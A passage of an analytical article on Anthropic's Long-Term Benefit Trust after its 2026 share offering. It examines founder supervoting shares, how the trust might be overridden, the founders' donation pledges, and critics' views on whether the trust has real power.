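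Anthropic's charter did not contain the override. Loops found that the September 2026 version required the trust's own consent, as well as supermajorities of other classes, to convert Class T into ordinary stock. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage its rights. Loops concluded that the override must be in the trust's own documents. Those documents can bind the trustees to accept a change they would have voted against.

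The public offering seems to have shifted power over the trust from investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In the filing's summary of the share classes, Anthropic says Class E carries votes "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Those matters could include the trust's powers, but neither description mentions the trust or the majority required, so Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but not established.

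The effect depends on how an override would count votes. It might still need a supermajority of the general vote. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion between them, which adds about 7 percentage points to the 50.1% from Class F. Together they have about 57%, and everyone else has about 43%. If *T* is the percentage needed to change the trust, then:

share of the other votes that the founders need = (*T* − 57) ÷ 43

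| Majority required (examples) | Share of the other votes that the founders need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 22% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 85% | 65% |

Many employees own Class A shares, so the founders could find some of these votes inside the company. Investors could not do the same without the founders, because 43% is not even a simple majority. Under this version, the founders can veto any shareholder attempt to weaken the trust.

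Alternatively, the founders and the employees might vote as two separate groups, and public shareholders would have no part in the decision. A change would take effect if four of the seven founders and enough employees approved it, even if every trustee and outside investor objected.

An employee vote would offer some protection, since many people joined Anthropic because of its mission and might refuse to weaken the trust. But OpenAI's staff helped force Altman's return in 2023 even though they had no formal vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, an override of the kind Mowshowitz describes would give Anthropic's founders and staff a legal way to do something similar.

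It would also give part of the decision to the people the trust is meant to supervise. Two of the seven founders, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and the president. A stronger version would exclude current executives from any vote on the trust's powers, or require an outside charity to agree as well.

If too many founders leave and Class F lapses, Class A will carry the whole general vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, because it will still elect most of the board. But if shareholders can still override the trust by a supermajority, outside investors could try to assemble that supermajority without any founder's votes.

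### The founders' pledges

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, so the pledges total about $112 billion. The pledges are revocable, so none of that money is certain to reach a charity.

Giving away stock usually means giving away votes, which can discourage founders from donating. Class F removes that problem. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

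A founder who intends to keep only a fifth of their shares has less to gain personally from a risky release. But that fifth would still be worth about $4 billion, and a founder who plans to give the rest to good causes may want the share price to rise so that those causes receive more money. The OpenAI Foundation has the same incentive. The trustees own no shares, so they don't have these reasons to favour growth.

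For AI safety, the pledges could matter more as a source of grants than as a restraint on Anthropic. If a tenth of the $112 billion went to safety work, that would be more than six times what the funders in the AI Safety Funder Bulletin expect to give in 2026. Researchers who accepted the money would face the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation's grantees.

### The argument over whether the trust has real power

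In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on his website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. He pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed, although the company cited the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety above profit.

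Anthropic has answered some of this. The trust can now elect four of seven directors, and Amazon and Google have no votes to put toward a supermajority. Anthropic took much longer to disclose the details. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed for its offering, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Earlier that month, loops had called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trust to elect particular people.

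The filing on 26 October included the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits, according to Rijo. His summary doesn't mention a voting agreement, but that agreement may no longer matter, because start-ups' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public. Still, donors, employees and the public had to judge the trust for three years without the trust agreement, its most important document. Anthropic published it only when it was selling shares to people legally entitled to such information. A funder should ask to see an agreement like this before relying on it, and ask the company to publish it straight away.

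Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, is sceptical of such structures in general. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, he argued that even creative governance struggles to contain the profit motive. He returned to the subject in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a discussion with Frazier (2026) about Anthropic's filing. One reason his earlier argument applies to Anthropic is that its employees, founders and chip suppliers all own shares, while the trustees own none and would need many of those people to cooperate if they replaced the company's leaders.

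Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she said that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider their safeguards. The trust's directors would then have to decide whether to accept lower sales, and Anthropic's rules leave them a good deal of discretion.

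The case for founder control is that it gives the company time to make such a choice. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. An investor who wanted to abolish the trust or sell the company would now need the founders' agreement. The founders left OpenAI to start a company that emphasised safety, so they may well use their votes to defend that aim.

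That argument is strong if the main threat to the mission is Wall Street, but much weaker if the threat is the founders' judgement. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A founder could sincerely believe that Anthropic must push capabilities forward quickly so that a more careful company stays in the lead. The trust was supposed to give someone without a stake in the company the power to disagree. That power would be much easier to trust if the trustees had filled Kreps's seat promptly, and if the founders had no part in any vote to overrule the trustees.
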